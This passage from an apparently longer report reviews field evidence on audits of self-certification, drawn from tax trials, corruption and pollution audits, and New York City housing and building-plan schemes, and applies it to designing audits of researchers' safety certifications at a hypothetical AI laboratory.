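In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent letters telling 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and that it might also review their earlier returns if it found irregularities. A control group of 3,449 people received no letter. The tax year was already over, so recipients could only change how much of their income they reported.

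Coleman (1996), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, compared how each group's reported income and state tax changed from 1993 to 1994. The differences between the groups were:

| Taxpayers | Extra income reported | Extra state tax | Standard error of the tax figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes up to $100,000 | $1,131 | $87 | $36 |
| The same, weighted to match the population | $573 | $41 | $24 |
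| Incomes over $100,000 | −$1,945 | −$288 | $2,482 |

The $87 is about 6% of the tax that similar people in the control group paid. It overstates the effect on ordinary taxpayers, because the department deliberately included many business owners and farmers. The weighted figure of $41 could be due to chance. A more precise measure, the balance people owed or were due when they filed, showed a clearer difference of $51.

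Most of the response came from people with business or farm income who also paid tax in quarterly instalments, which suggests that nobody was withholding it for them. They paid $186 more than similar people in the control group, while the difference was $36 for everyone else with an income up to $100,000. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, also reports a much stronger effect among people with more opportunity to evade.

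The results for high earners are less clear. The average in the table is consistent with anything from a fall of about $5,200 to a rise of about $4,600. A rank-based test, which a few enormous incomes cannot distort, pointed to a modest fall. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), by the same three economists, describes a sharp fall in this group's reported income and suggests that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. If so, the return is an opening offer, and a taxpayer who expects to bargain has a reason to start low. The sample of 582 people, including controls, is small for such a conclusion, but it is still a reason to avoid vague certifications. A researcher who expects an audit might put effort into finding a defensible reading of "safeguards on" instead of checking the safeguards.

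Coleman also used a computer program to find the most responsive taxpayers. It identified a group, about 1% of the population, that paid $736 more on average, but Coleman warns that such searches tend to exaggerate effects. A laboratory that announced a higher audit rate and then reported only the results of its most improved team would exaggerate the effect of the announcement in the same way.

Taking the warning seriously delayed some people's returns. Among middle-income taxpayers in the business and farm group, 8.2% of those who received the letter filed late, compared with 4.9% of the controls. Researchers who expect an audit may also take longer to sign, which would reduce the time that self-certification saves. In a parallel trial, the department offered extra telephone help to 3,448 people. Only 14% used it, and it had no net effect on the tax they paid.

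The Minnesota trial tested only one letter in one year, so its results cannot separate the effect of the promised audit from that of the threatened look-back. A newspaper report on the letters that February may also have made the threat more believable.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, ran a larger trial in Denmark. The tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The earlier audits and the letters both raised self-reported income, but neither changed the income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported to the agency.

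### Income that somebody else has reported

The Danish audits show why there was so little evasion to change. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties had reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. In tax, an employer's wage report serves as an independent record, and people seldom contradict such a record.

People were not randomly assigned types of income. Those who want to hide earnings may choose work that leaves no record, so some of the gap may reflect differences between people rather than between types of income. Auditors also judge wages partly by what the employer reported, so if an employer and an employee agreed to hide part of a salary, the return might look honest. Similarly, a faulty network log at an AI laboratory could hide a false certification from the auditor.

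The British evidence is more mixed. Advani, Elming and Shaw's *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023) uses more than 53,000 random audits of people who file their own tax returns. It is mainly about what people do after an audit, but the 2019 version also describes what the auditors found. More than one in three filers had underreported. Third-party information about a source of income did not predict whether somebody had misreported it, but it did predict smaller misreported amounts. The IRS's figures on documented and undocumented income also measure amounts of money, not how many people misreport.

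This qualification matters for certifications, which are either true or false, because independent records might make false statements less serious without making them much rarer. But people can easily get an amount slightly wrong even with a payslip in hand, whereas whether a job opened an outside connection is a yes-or-no fact. The Danish pattern therefore seems the better guide for statements about yes-or-no facts, and the British one for statements with more room for error, such as which filters ran at which threshold.

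Records can only deter people who know about them. Employees generally know that their employer reports their wages, but a researcher who has never heard of the storage access logs has no reason to be more careful because of them, even if they are useful to the auditor. A laboratory could show researchers the relevant records on the certification form, next to the statement they are about to sign.

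### Announced audits of public money

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied village governments in Indonesia that were building roads with public funds. In randomly chosen villages, an announcement raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The trial covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

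To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers independently estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' official accounts. The announcement reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, more than enough to justify the cost of the audits.

The engineers measured roads in both groups. If Olken had counted only what the government auditors found, the villages that were sure to be audited would have looked more corrupt because auditors went there. An AI laboratory that doubled the share of experiments it audited and then counted the false certifications it found would have the same problem, since the count could rise even if researchers had become more honest.

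Olken also tried getting more villagers involved in monitoring the projects, which had little effect on average. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that this reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Labourers know whether they were paid, but few people can tell by looking how much gravel is under a road. Colleagues at a laboratory might similarly notice that someone had switched off a safeguard, but would be unlikely to notice that a reward program was reading a model's reasoning.

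*Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) tested a much smaller change in Brazil, where a randomised policy temporarily raised some local governments' annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited money involved in procurement corruption fell by about 10 points, and the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points. Zamboni and Litschig found no evidence of an effect on primary health care, measured by user surveys, or on whether cash transfers went to eligible people.

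One likely reason for the difference is that purchasing leaves bids and invoices that an auditor can read, while a patient's satisfaction depends on many things that no auditor could trace to a mayor. The trial's main weakness is that the increase in audit risk was temporary, so officials may have postponed some corruption until the risk fell again.

A 96-point rise in audit risk led to an eight-point fall in Indonesia, and a 20-point rise led to a 10-point fall in Brazil, about six times as much per point. The outcomes and penalties differed, so the ratio means little, but the comparison does suggest that a laboratory need not make audits certain to change behaviour. Raising the invented laboratory's coverage from 5% to the 16% that its deterrence calculation requires would be a change closer in size to the Brazilian one. Its rate of false certifications could not fall by ten points, though,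 because only 2% are false to begin with.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

More audits do not always improve compliance much. In Gujarat, researchers worked with the state pollution regulator on a trial of 960 industrial plants (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for plants in the treatment group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

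In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that inspectors had been doing their job, with plants in the treatment group more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for violating pollution standards. But citations seldom led to large costs. Using records of 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, they estimated that the costs of regulation fell mainly on extremely polluting plants. Inspectors who chose their own targets sought out such plants, while random visits rarely reached one, so the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant only about half as much as one in the control group.

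When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute the most ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

The threefold difference is weaker evidence against a random floor than it looks, because it comes from simulations with an economic model, not directly from the randomised comparison, and depends on how this regulator punished violations. Pollution is also unusually easy to target, since a plant with a dirty boiler this year will probably have one next year, while a new fault in shared reward code has no history for auditors to follow. The regulator's information was poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The simulations also leave out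 the value of random audits for measurement.

The lesson about consequences applies more easily to laboratories. If a laboratory doubled its audit coverage from 5% to 10% but answered most findings with an email reminder, researchers would have little reason to behave differently, as in the Gujarat trial.

### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

The plants in Gujarat also had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

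In a two-year trial, the researchers changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund. Independent staff also repeated some of the auditors' measurements (a "back-check"). The auditors began to report more truthfully and falsely passed many fewer plants as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, although the legal limit had not changed.

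The researchers changed several things together, so the trial gives no clean estimate of the effect of back-checks alone or independent pay alone. The original system was also so corrupt that it left a lot of room for improvement. Few AI laboratories would have auditors who invent measurements for a fee, but they could easily have auditors whose promotion depends on a research director, or whose team the research division can cut from its budget. Those auditors would also have something to lose by reporting a false certification.

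Even an auditor with a secure budget has a reason to pass a doubtful case, because a finding leads to an interview, a dispute and a look-back review, while a pass takes one line. The laboratory should give auditors extra time for each finding, so that reporting one doesn't put them behind on their quota. It could also assign auditors to teams at random and change the assignments every quarter.

The readings just below the legal limit are a useful warning sign. If four errors require a division to recheck all its certifications, as in the mortgage examiners' rule, auditors who want to spare a division this work will tend to report three. A laboratory with many divisions could watch for an unusual number of audits that report exactly three errors.

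Back-checks can miss an idle auditor when violations are rare. Suppose an auditor examines 50 certifications, and a second auditor repeats five of those audits, looking only for false certifications that the first auditor passed. If the first auditor has stopped opening files, they will have passed one false certification on average. The second auditor has a one-in-ten chance of drawing it and, if it is drawn, an 80% chance of recognising it, so the back-check exposes the idle auditor only about 8% of the time.

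In Gujarat, by contrast, every reading was a number that someone else could measure again, whether or not the plant was breaking the law. A laboratory can get the same benefit by requiring auditors to record specific facts, such as how many outbound connections a job attempted and which version of the reward code it loaded. Repeating any audit then tests whether the original auditor looked. If an auditor made up the entries for ten of the 50 audits, five back-checks would include at least one of those about 69% of the time. If the auditor made up 25, the chance would be 97%. This takes 25 repeated audits a quarter, a tenth of the laboratory's usual 250.

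Back-checks of this kind show whether auditors do the work. To learn whether the work is good enough to expose a well-hidden problem, the laboratory would still have to test the auditors with planted false certifications.

### How long an audit's effect lasts

The British tax data cover people for much longer than the trials of warning letters. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, selected taxpayers for audit at random between 1998/99 and 2008/09, without telling them the selection was random. Advani and colleagues compared them with people HMRC could have selected in the same year but did not. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years afterwards, and the additional tax came to 1.5 times the amount the audits themselves recovered.

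Only people whom the auditors had found in error changed their behaviour, and they did so whether or not they were penalised. The effect lasted longer for stable sources of income than for volatile ones. The explanation that fits this pattern is that an audit gives HMRC a snapshot of somebody's true income, which makes it harder for that person to report much less the following year. Advani and colleagues argue that the pattern rules out the two simplest explanations. If people had come to fear a larger penalty, the effect should have been permanent, and if they had raised their estimate of the chance of being caught, it should have faded at the same speed for every kind of income.

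An AI laboratory could use this by storing a snapshot of the verified sandbox configuration, the list of datasets and the version of the reward code after each audit. Software would then compare the team's later certifications against the snapshot. The sandbox part might stay useful for a year if the team keeps the same template, but reward code can change every week. The effect of an audit at a laboratory would therefore probably fade in less than the five years seen in the tax data.

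The British study has some weaknesses. HMRC had not set aside a control group, so the researchers built one afterwards. HMRC never audited about a third of the people on its audit list, mostly because it had too few staff. It also audited too few people a second time to show whether they had become more honest, so the study measures only what people reported.

The lasting effect may be larger in the United States. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, against $5 for people in the bottom half. Much of this comes from later years, in which an audit produces at least three times as much revenue as it did at first. They estimated that later effect from randomly selected audits, but the rest of the study is observational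 and uses the IRS's accounts and enforcement logs and a 40% fall in audits between the tax years 2010 and 2014. Advani and colleagues cite another study of random US audits, from 2006 to 2009, in which the later effect was about 1.5 times the direct one, as in Britain. The size of the effect is uncertain, but in all three studies it exceeds what the audit itself recovers.

An audit's thoroughness seems to affect later compliance. Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues (2024), in *Do Tax Audits Have a Dynamic Impact?*, examined company tax records in Rwanda and found that audits raised reported income and tax for three years. Comprehensive audits clearly improved compliance, while the evidence for narrow ones was mixed. This was not a randomised trial, and the tax authority may have chosen different kinds of companies for each type of audit. A laboratory experiment by Kasper and Alm, in *Audits,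 Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, avoids that problem by varying how much undeclared income the audits detected. Participants became more compliant after effective audits and less compliant after ineffective ones.

An audit that passes a false certification may therefore be worse than no audit, because a researcher who lied now knows that the auditors can miss it. At 80% sensitivity, this happens about once a quarter at the invented laboratory. At 50%, it happens to half of the liars who are audited. This is another reason to examine fewer experiments properly rather than skim many.

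Some experiments with students have found that people comply less immediately after an audit, apparently because they think another is unlikely to follow soon. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in craters, believing that a shell would not land in the same place twice. Advani and colleagues found no sign of it among British taxpayers. A laboratory can still guard against it by drawing a fresh sample every quarter and reminding researchers that a recent audit does not exempt them.

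Studies of how people behave after an audit don't measure its effect on people who were never audited. If the invented laboratory's 5,000 certifications come from 625 researchers who sign eight each, its auditors identify about four false certifications a quarter, from at most four researchers. Even if all four certified truthfully for years afterwards, the effect on the whole laboratory would be small. Most of any deterrence has to come from what the other 621 expect, and the announcements in Minnesota, Indonesia and Brazil are better evidence of that effect.

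### Taxpayers and research staff

Researchers may certify something every week and socialize with their auditors, whereas taxpayers deal with strangers at an agency, perhaps once in a decade. News of an audit, or of a lenient auditor, would spread through a laboratory within days, so an announcement of audits could become credible faster than in Minnesota but also lose its effect faster. Friendly contact also makes it awkward for auditors to report a colleague, even without the fees that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat.

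A researcher gains days instead of money but also has less to fear than a corrupt official who might be prosecuted, and these differences may partly offset each other. None of the trials tested a penalty like losing the right to self-certify for a quarter, so they offer no direct evidence on whether it would deter anyone.

Professional norms could matter more than either. Many researchers take pride in reporting their methods accurately, but some, possibly including the same people, see compliance forms as a nuisance that deserves little thought. Minnesota tested an appeal to norms by sending about 20,000 taxpayers a letter saying that most people do not cheat, and Coleman reports a modest rise in the tax they paid. This result is weak support for telling researchers that 98% of certifications are true, but doing so would cost almost nothing.

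A laboratory could run its own trial instead of relying on results from tax offices. It would have to randomise by team, because colleagues talk to each other. Suppose it announced 16% audit coverage to half of its teams and 5% to the others, and the higher rate cut false certifications from 2% of experiments to 1%. Checks that catch 80% of false certifications would then find them in 1.6% of the experiments checked in the low-coverage group and 0.8% in the high-coverage group. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory would have to check about 2,900 experiments in each group, more than the 2,500 that each group starts in a quarter. If faults cluster within teams enough to double that number, the trial would take three quarters.

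Auditors could not open that many files by hand, so the laboratory would need software to compare every certification with the logs. Like Olken's engineers, the software would have to treat both groups alike. The laboratory would also have to fix the faults it found without penalising anyone outside the announced audits, because otherwise every researcher would in effect face 100% coverage. If a laboratory had such software, it should probably run it on every certification permanently and keep its auditors for statements that cannot be checked against the logs.

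## Records of self-certified repairs and building plans in New York City

New York City has run two self-certification schemes for much longer than the year or two that a field trial usually lasts, and it publishes counts of what its checks find. Landlords certify that they have repaired hazards in apartments, and architects and engineers certify that building plans comply with the law. In both schemes, the city generally accepts the signature and checks some cases afterwards, as the invented laboratory would.

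### Landlords who certify their own repairs

When an inspector from the city's Department of Housing Preservation and Development (HPD) finds a hazard in an apartment, the landlord gets a notice of violation with a deadline. The most serious violations, class C or "immediately hazardous", include lead paint, mice, missing window guards and lack of heat. Landlords have 24 hours to fix most of them, 14 days for doors that should close by themselves in a fire, and 21 days for lead paint, mold and pests. They then sign a certification of correction. In most cases HPD closes the violation after 70 days, unless an inspector has gone back and found the hazard still there. HPD then calls the certification false, whatever the landlord intended.

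A 2019 law makes HPD audit at least 15% of class C certifications each year. It has done far more than that, according to HPD's *Report to City Council* for 2025:

| Year | Certifications | Completed reinspections | Share reinspected | False share of those | Penalties collected | Penalties per false certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79,831 | 15,602 | 20% | 30% | $85,130 | about $18 |
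| 2023 | 103,672 | 50,803 | 49% | 34% | $58,125 | about $3.40 |
| 2024 | 128,815 | 66,505 | 52% | 33% | $43,750 | about $2.00 |
| 2025 | 117,574 | 55,754 | 47% | 32% | $60,100 | about $3.40 |

The chance of a reinspection more than doubled in 2023, mainly because a new rule required HPD to attempt one for every certified repair of a self-closing door. The share of certifications that were false stayed at about a third, though it should have fallen if a higher chance of detection deterred landlords by itself.

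Weak enforcement may be the reason. New York City Council's *Local Law 71 of 2023* (2023) sets a penalty of $500 to $1,000 for falsely certifying a class C repair. Inspectors found 17,811 false certifications in 2025, so the minimum penalties would have totaled $8.9 million. HPD began 23 court cases and collected $60,100, or about $3.40 per false certification. With a 47% chance of reinspection, a landlord who certified falsely faced an average penalty of about $1.60, less than the cost of almost any repair.

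Landlords lose little else when an inspector catches a false certification. The violation stays open, as it would have if they had never certified the repair. If no inspector comes, or nobody lets the inspector in, the violation usually closes with the hazard still there. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% therefore makes a false certification less likely to succeed, but still leaves landlords with little to lose by trying.

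Raising the statutory penalty did not visibly help either. HPD's *Report to the City Council* for the year to June 2022 gave the penalty as $50 to $250. By 2023 it was $500 to $1,000, but HPD was taking fewer landlords to court. In the year to June 2022 it found 3,703 false certifications and began 40 cases, or one for every 93 false certifications. In 2025 it began one for every 774. HPD's figures for 2025 also appear to show 3,733 buildings with a new false certification and another in the previous five years.

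HPD has to seek these penalties in housing court, which takes lawyers and time. In 2019, it generally started a case once a building had five false certifications for class B (hazardous) or class C violations, according to its *Local Law 117 Report to City Council FY19*. HPD also brings comprehensive cases, which seek the repair of everything wrong with a building. Chen (2026) reports in *New York City's Most Serious Housing Violations Stay Open for Months* that HPD opened 134 of these cases in 2025, compared with 500 to 600 a year before 2020. In one of them, the city took nearly four years to win a penalty of over $2 million. Two months after the mayor announced the penalty, the landlord had not paid and was appealing.

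HPD may also have been reluctant to win large penalties. A housing attorney told Chen that such penalties could lead landlords to abandon their buildings, leaving the city with the mortgages and unpaid bills.

### Other reasons for a steady false share

These figures fit the view that detection deters little when it has no consequences, as the extra inspections in Gujarat also suggested. They don't prove it, because nobody kept a comparable group of landlords at the old reinspection rate. Without the extra reinspections, the share of false certifications might have risen to 40%.

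HPD also chose only some of the certifications at random. Besides its random audits, it tries to reinspect every certified door and lead paint repair, and to return whenever a tenant disputes a certification. (Tenants disputed only about 1% of class C certifications in 2025.) The 2022 sample therefore represents a different group of repairs from the 2025 sample.

The mix of hazards changed too. Mice and roaches accounted for about 44% of false certifications in the year to June 2022, while pests accounted for 26% in 2025. Half of the reinspected pest certifications were false in 2025. If the same was true in the earlier period, the false share for all other hazards rose from about 22% to 28%, even though the overall share hardly changed. Part of that rise could come from adding so many doors.

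Pests can also return after a real repair. The City of New York's *Rental Ripoff Recap* (2026) says that getting rid of them can take at least three months, although landlords have 21 days. A landlord might pay for proper treatment, certify it truthfully and still have mice when the inspector arrives, and the inspector sees the apartment only as it is that day. If an AI laboratory keeps its logs long enough, auditors can check what the sandbox was doing during the experiment instead of guessing whether a fault appeared later.

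In 2025 inspectors completed only 75% of the reinspections they attempted, and HPD excludes the rest when it calculates the share of certifications that were false. Among all the certifications inspectors tried to check, the false share ranges from 24%, if every repair they failed to see was real, to 49%, if none was. Financial auditors would report 49%, because they generally count an item they cannot examine as a failure. That would be harsh here, since a tenant being at work when the inspector arrives is not evidence that the landlord lied.

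The differences between hazards are more informative than the total:

| Hazard | False share of completed reinspections, 2025 | Can the violation close without a completed reinspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Pests | 50% | Yes |
| Notices about and access to heating systems | 42% | Yes |
| Window guards | 31% | Yes |
| Self-closing doors | 30% | Yes |
| Mold | 14% | No |
| Heat and hot water | 13% | Yes |
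| Lead paint | 2% | No |

HPD tries to reinspect every certified repair of both doors and lead paint, yet the share of false certifications is 30% for doors and 2% for lead paint. One difference is that a door violation can close even if the inspector never gets in, whereas a lead paint violation stays open until someone has inspected the repair. A landlord who falsely certifies a lead paint repair therefore gains nothing when an inspector can't get in. The same is true of mold. Heat doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because tenants without heat complain again. Removing lead paint is also a different kind of job from fixing a door, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

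HPD points out that because 98% of lead paint certifications are true, the rule keeps many violations open after a proper repair. But the rule may be one reason the certifications are true, and if so, relaxing it would make them less reliable. A laboratory could apply the same principle by letting researchers start a self-certified experiment at once but refusing to use the resulting model in a product until an auditor had completed a check. Researchers would then gain much less from a false certification.

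### A watchlist of 100 buildings

Since January 2025, HPD has put 100 apartment buildings a year on a Certification Watchlist. To qualify, a building must have had more than 20 class B or C violations (excluding pest violations) certified as corrected in the previous year, at least four of them falsely. If more than 100 buildings qualify, HPD selects those with the most false certifications. For the rest of the year, HPD cannot close violations in these buildings based on the landlord's certification unless it has attempted at least two reinspections.

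The minimum of four had no effect, because every building on the 2025 list had at least 27 false certifications. Ranking by number favours large buildings, and those on the list averaged 84 apartments. In one listed building only 11% of certifications were false, so its landlord must have filed at least 245 certifications. A smaller building with 25 certifications, all false, would not have made the list. Ranking by number lets HPD reach more open hazards per building, but a laboratory that wanted to find its least careful teams would also have to look at the rate of false certifications.

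For over 97% of the 2025 certifications, HPD either inspected the repair or tried twice to do so. The watchlist resembles Harrington's target group of closely watched firms, except that a building leaves the list when 100 other buildings have done worse.

HPD reports that the share of certifications that were false in these buildings fell by 10% from the first five months of 2025 to the next five, and credits the programme. It does not say whether the share fell by a tenth, such as from 40% to 36%, or by ten percentage points. The *Rental Ripoff Recap* instead describes a 10% fall in the number of false certifications, which could happen simply because landlords certified fewer repairs.

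The annual report also contains a larger discrepancy. It says that certifications in the watchlist buildings fell by 31% from 2024 to 2025 and violations by 22%, and suggests that landlords had become less willing to certify unfinished work. Its own counts show certifications rising by 3%, from 19,690 to 20,317, and violations falling by 3%, from 27,655 to 26,905.

HPD may have mixed up two lists. In announcing the 2026 watchlist, HPD (2026) says the 100 buildings on it certified over 20,000 violations in 2025, 7,500 of them falsely. The annual report gives almost the same totals, 20,317 and 7,563, for the 2025 list, although only 44 buildings were on both lists. If the totals belong to the 2026 list, the 31% fall could be right for the 2025 buildings. Until HPD corrects the report, neither version is good evidence of an effect.

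Even the apparent rise in false certifications is hard to interpret. According to the report, 27% of the buildings' certifications were false in 2024 and 37% in 2025. Both figures seem to be shares of all certifications, including those that no inspector checked. Inspectors checked more certifications in 2025, so they would have found more false ones even if landlords had behaved as before.

There was no control group, and HPD chose the buildings because they had just had a very bad year. Some of that would have been due to bad luck or a temporary problem, such as a manager who has since left. On average, such buildings do better the next year even without help, an effect called regression to the mean. If 200 equally bad buildings varied only by chance, about half of the worst 100 one year would drop out of the worst 100 the next. So the absence of 56 of the 2025 buildings from the 2026 list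 is not evidence of success.

Regression to the mean is a weaker objection to the 10% fall, because HPD compared two periods that both came after the year it used for selection. Temporary problems from that year may have largely passed by January. But if they fade slowly, the second five months would still look better than the first. HPD could test whether the list caused the fall by randomly choosing 100 of the worst 200 buildings for the list and reinspecting an equal random sample of certifications in both groups.

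The share of false certifications fell during 2025 at only ten of the 44 buildings that returned to the list. HPD sued over false certifications at 16 of the buildings on the 2025 list, and these made up most of its 23 cases that year. A listed landlord thus had a 16% chance of such a lawsuit, far higher than the chance for other landlords.

In the *Rental Ripoff Recap*, the city proposes to explore an automatic fee or fine, which wouldn't depend on a lawsuit, each time a watchlist reinspection finds a false certification. A $100 fee on 7,500 false certifications would bring in $750,000, more than 12 times what HPD collected in 2025. The fee would require a change in the law. A city official says in *Mamdani admin proposes more fines, fees, enforcement for city landlords* (Burke, 2026) that the report's recommendations will take several years to carry out. Housing officials also want judges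 to speed up four types of landlord case, but false certification is not among the four listed in *PolicyPro* (Spivack, 2026).

### Plans certified by architects and engineers

New York's Department of Buildings (DOB) normally examines building plans before it issues a permit. Since 1995, a licensed architect or engineer has been able to skip most of that examination by certifying that the plans follow the building code and zoning rules. An architect told Architectural Record that this can save three or four months. In 2008 the city's Independent Budget Office estimated that ending self-certification would require 69 more staff and $7.5 million a year.

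DOB's procedures called for auditing 20% of these applications. The comptroller, the city's elected financial officer, evaluated the audits in the *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003). DOB had met the target in fiscal year 2001 and found errors in 59% of the plans it audited. The comptroller's staff examined 73 applications and found errors in 67%. That difference could be due to chance because the sample was so small. The more serious finding was that DOB had already audited 25 of the 73 applications and missed problems in 14 of them.

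Officials said the selection should be random, but only the Manhattan office chose applications that way. The other offices said they considered a project's complexity, its location and the applicant's record, but they kept no documents showing how. DOB also had no database of audit findings by applicant, so it could not easily tell whether an applicant had made mistakes before. A laboratory would need such a database before it could run a look-back review.

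In 2004 the Department of Buildings (DOB) issued written rules that required random selection and an audit within ten business days of the permit. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’s Audit* (2011) found that DOB had selected 10,094 applications and amendments in fiscal year 2010 but audited only 5,543 of them. Actual coverage was about 11%, but the city published a figure of 24.4% because DOB had included zoning reviews and special audits. Officials said that auditors skipped assigned cases when they had too much work or more urgent tasks.

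The 11% is uncertain because DOB could not produce a reliable list to sample from. Its lists contained duplicates, unexplained gaps in the numbering and missing names. In Brooklyn and Queens, DOB also left new buildings and major alterations out of the sample. It reviewed those plans for zoning, but not for fire safety or escape routes. DOB reasoned that a building's height and position are very hard to correct once construction has begun, while other faults are easier to fix before anyone moves in. That is a sensible reason to check zoning first, but it doesn't explain why nobody audited the other parts of those plans.

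### Failure rates from 20% to 84%

Published failure rates for self-certified plans vary enormously, partly because they count different things:

| Period | Plans | What counts as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | All types | Any error | 59% |
| 2006 | New buildings | Breach of the building code | 57% |
| 2006 | New buildings | Notice that the city may revoke the permit | 41% |
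| 2007 | New buildings | The same notice | 51% |
| 2008 | 869 recently checked plans | Any objection | 84% |
| Fiscal 2010 | All types | Revocation notice | 20% |

The 57% comes from *Architectural Record*, and *Self-Certification Crackdown Sparks NY Turf War* (Davis, 2007) gives the two figures below it. The figures are compatible if some plans broke the code in ways that did not justify a notice threatening to revoke the permit. If they describe the same audits, about seven in ten of the faulty plans led to a notice.

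Insurance Journal, citing the *New York Post*, reported the 84% figure as the share of plans that "violate zoning rules". It is actually the share with at least one objection (727 of 869), and an auditor can find many things to object to in a single plan. The 20% figure for fiscal 2010 is not evidence that architects had become more careful since 2007, because it covers small renovations as well as new buildings, and two boroughs had excluded their largest projects from the sample.

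Only the notice rates for new buildings, which rose from 41% to 51%, are directly comparable. Plans may have got worse, or auditors may have got stricter. In a widely publicised case in 2006, DOB found that one Brooklyn architect's plans for more than 30 properties were misleading or reckless. The architect had labelled entire floors as mezzanines to get around height limits. An AI laboratory could avoid this confusion by publishing separate counts of certifications that contained any error, contained an error affecting safety, or led to a sanction.

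### Fewer audits and a stricter form

The Department of Buildings audited 13.4% of permit applications for compliance with the construction code in fiscal year 2019 and only 1.6% in fiscal year 2022, according to The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole*. Professionals self-certified between 56% and 61% of permitted jobs in each year from 2018 to 2022, up from 35% of applications in 2001. An architect who self-certifies 20 plans a year would have about a 1% chance of going a year without an audit if the department audited 20% of plans, and about a 72% chance if it audited 1.6%.

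DOB said it needed fewer audits because its new online filing system, DOB NOW, prevents many of the faults that auditors used to find. Applicants can no longer leave essential sections blank or choose options that don't apply to their type of project. The new system also could not yet record audits, which may explain some of the drop. Nearly half of the audits in 2022 led to revocation notices, but those audits covered only the few projects still filed in the old system, so the rate is weak evidence about projects filed in DOB NOW.

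A stricter form can stop contradictions and omissions, but an applicant can still complete it with false information. In two enforcement cases from June 2026, DOB (2026) audited 14 plans by an architect and nine by an engineer, and found that both had filed projects as minor alterations although the plans changed a building's use, exits or occupancy. Such changes count as major alterations, which DOB checks for zoning before it accepts the plans. Researchers could likewise avoid a mandatory review by describing a risky experiment as routine. Auditors would be unlikely to catch this unless every experiment had a minimum chance of being randomly selected for audit.

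Even a full examination of plans would miss some faults. *DOB's processes for auditing professionally certified plans*, from citymeetings.nyc, records a city council hearing where officials discussed a building that had partly collapsed after an engineer certified plans for work on its facade. The plans contained an error about a column, which the officials said DOB's examiners would not have caught because they normally check zoning, fire safety and exits but not structural stability. Finding the error would have required someone to take the drawings to the site. When a council member asked what share of certified plans DOB audits each year, the officials described their zoning reviews and a planned risk-based programme but gave no number.

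The current rules, in DOB's *Buildings Bulletin 2025-005* (2025), replaced those of 2004. They provide for audits of a "representative sample" after DOB issues permits, but don't state a percentage. DOB checks all new buildings, major alterations and enlargements for zoning before accepting the plans, and may audit any plan after a complaint. Since July 2025, architects and engineers can no longer certify plans for supporting an excavation or strengthening a foundation from below, where an error could damage the building next door, so DOB reviews those plans before issuing a permit.

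### Losing the right to certify

Unlike HPD, DOB can take away a right that the signer uses all the time, the right to certify plans. An architect who loses it has to wait for a full examination of every later plan, perhaps three or four months each time, which is a far larger loss for a busy office than a $500 fine.

DOB seldom imposes it for one bad plan. After a failed audit, the applicant normally meets the auditor and corrects the drawings, roughly as in an ordinary examination. DOB can also stop construction or revoke the permit, which is expensive if the walls are already up. But an applicant who fixes the drawings in time loses little from certifying them wrongly, much like a landlord whose violation stays open.

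Suppose an architect loses the right to certify after four failed audits, the number in one of DOB's cases. If auditors recognised every bad plan, the architect could expect to file about 20 bad plans before the fourth failure with 20% of plans audited, and 250 with 1.6% audited. Most architects would retire before filing 250. DOB's targeted audits therefore matter, because examining 14 of one architect's plans together can establish a pattern that random audits would take decades to reveal.

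For years DOB relied on bargaining to remove people from the scheme. The architect with the false mezzanines gave up the right to certify in 2006 in exchange for DOB's promise not to refer the case to the state, which licenses architects. A 2007 state law allowed DOB to exclude people who had misrepresented their plans. The state's education department objected that this created a second disciplinary system, and an architects' representative doubted that DOB could tell deliberate evasion from ordinary mistakes. DOB must prove its case at a hearing before it can exclude anyone. Voluntary surrender is faster and remains common. At least 23 architects and engineers gave up the right in 2022.

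Another architect surrendered two privileges in 2016, including the right to sign off final inspections of finished work. DOB later audited people who had given up that right and found that he had signed off 44 final inspections anyway. DOB charged him with making false statements, and he settled in June 2026. DOB's systems had evidently still accepted his signature, so a laboratory that suspends a researcher from self-certification should have its software block the form.

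## Honest mistakes, false statements and the penalties for each

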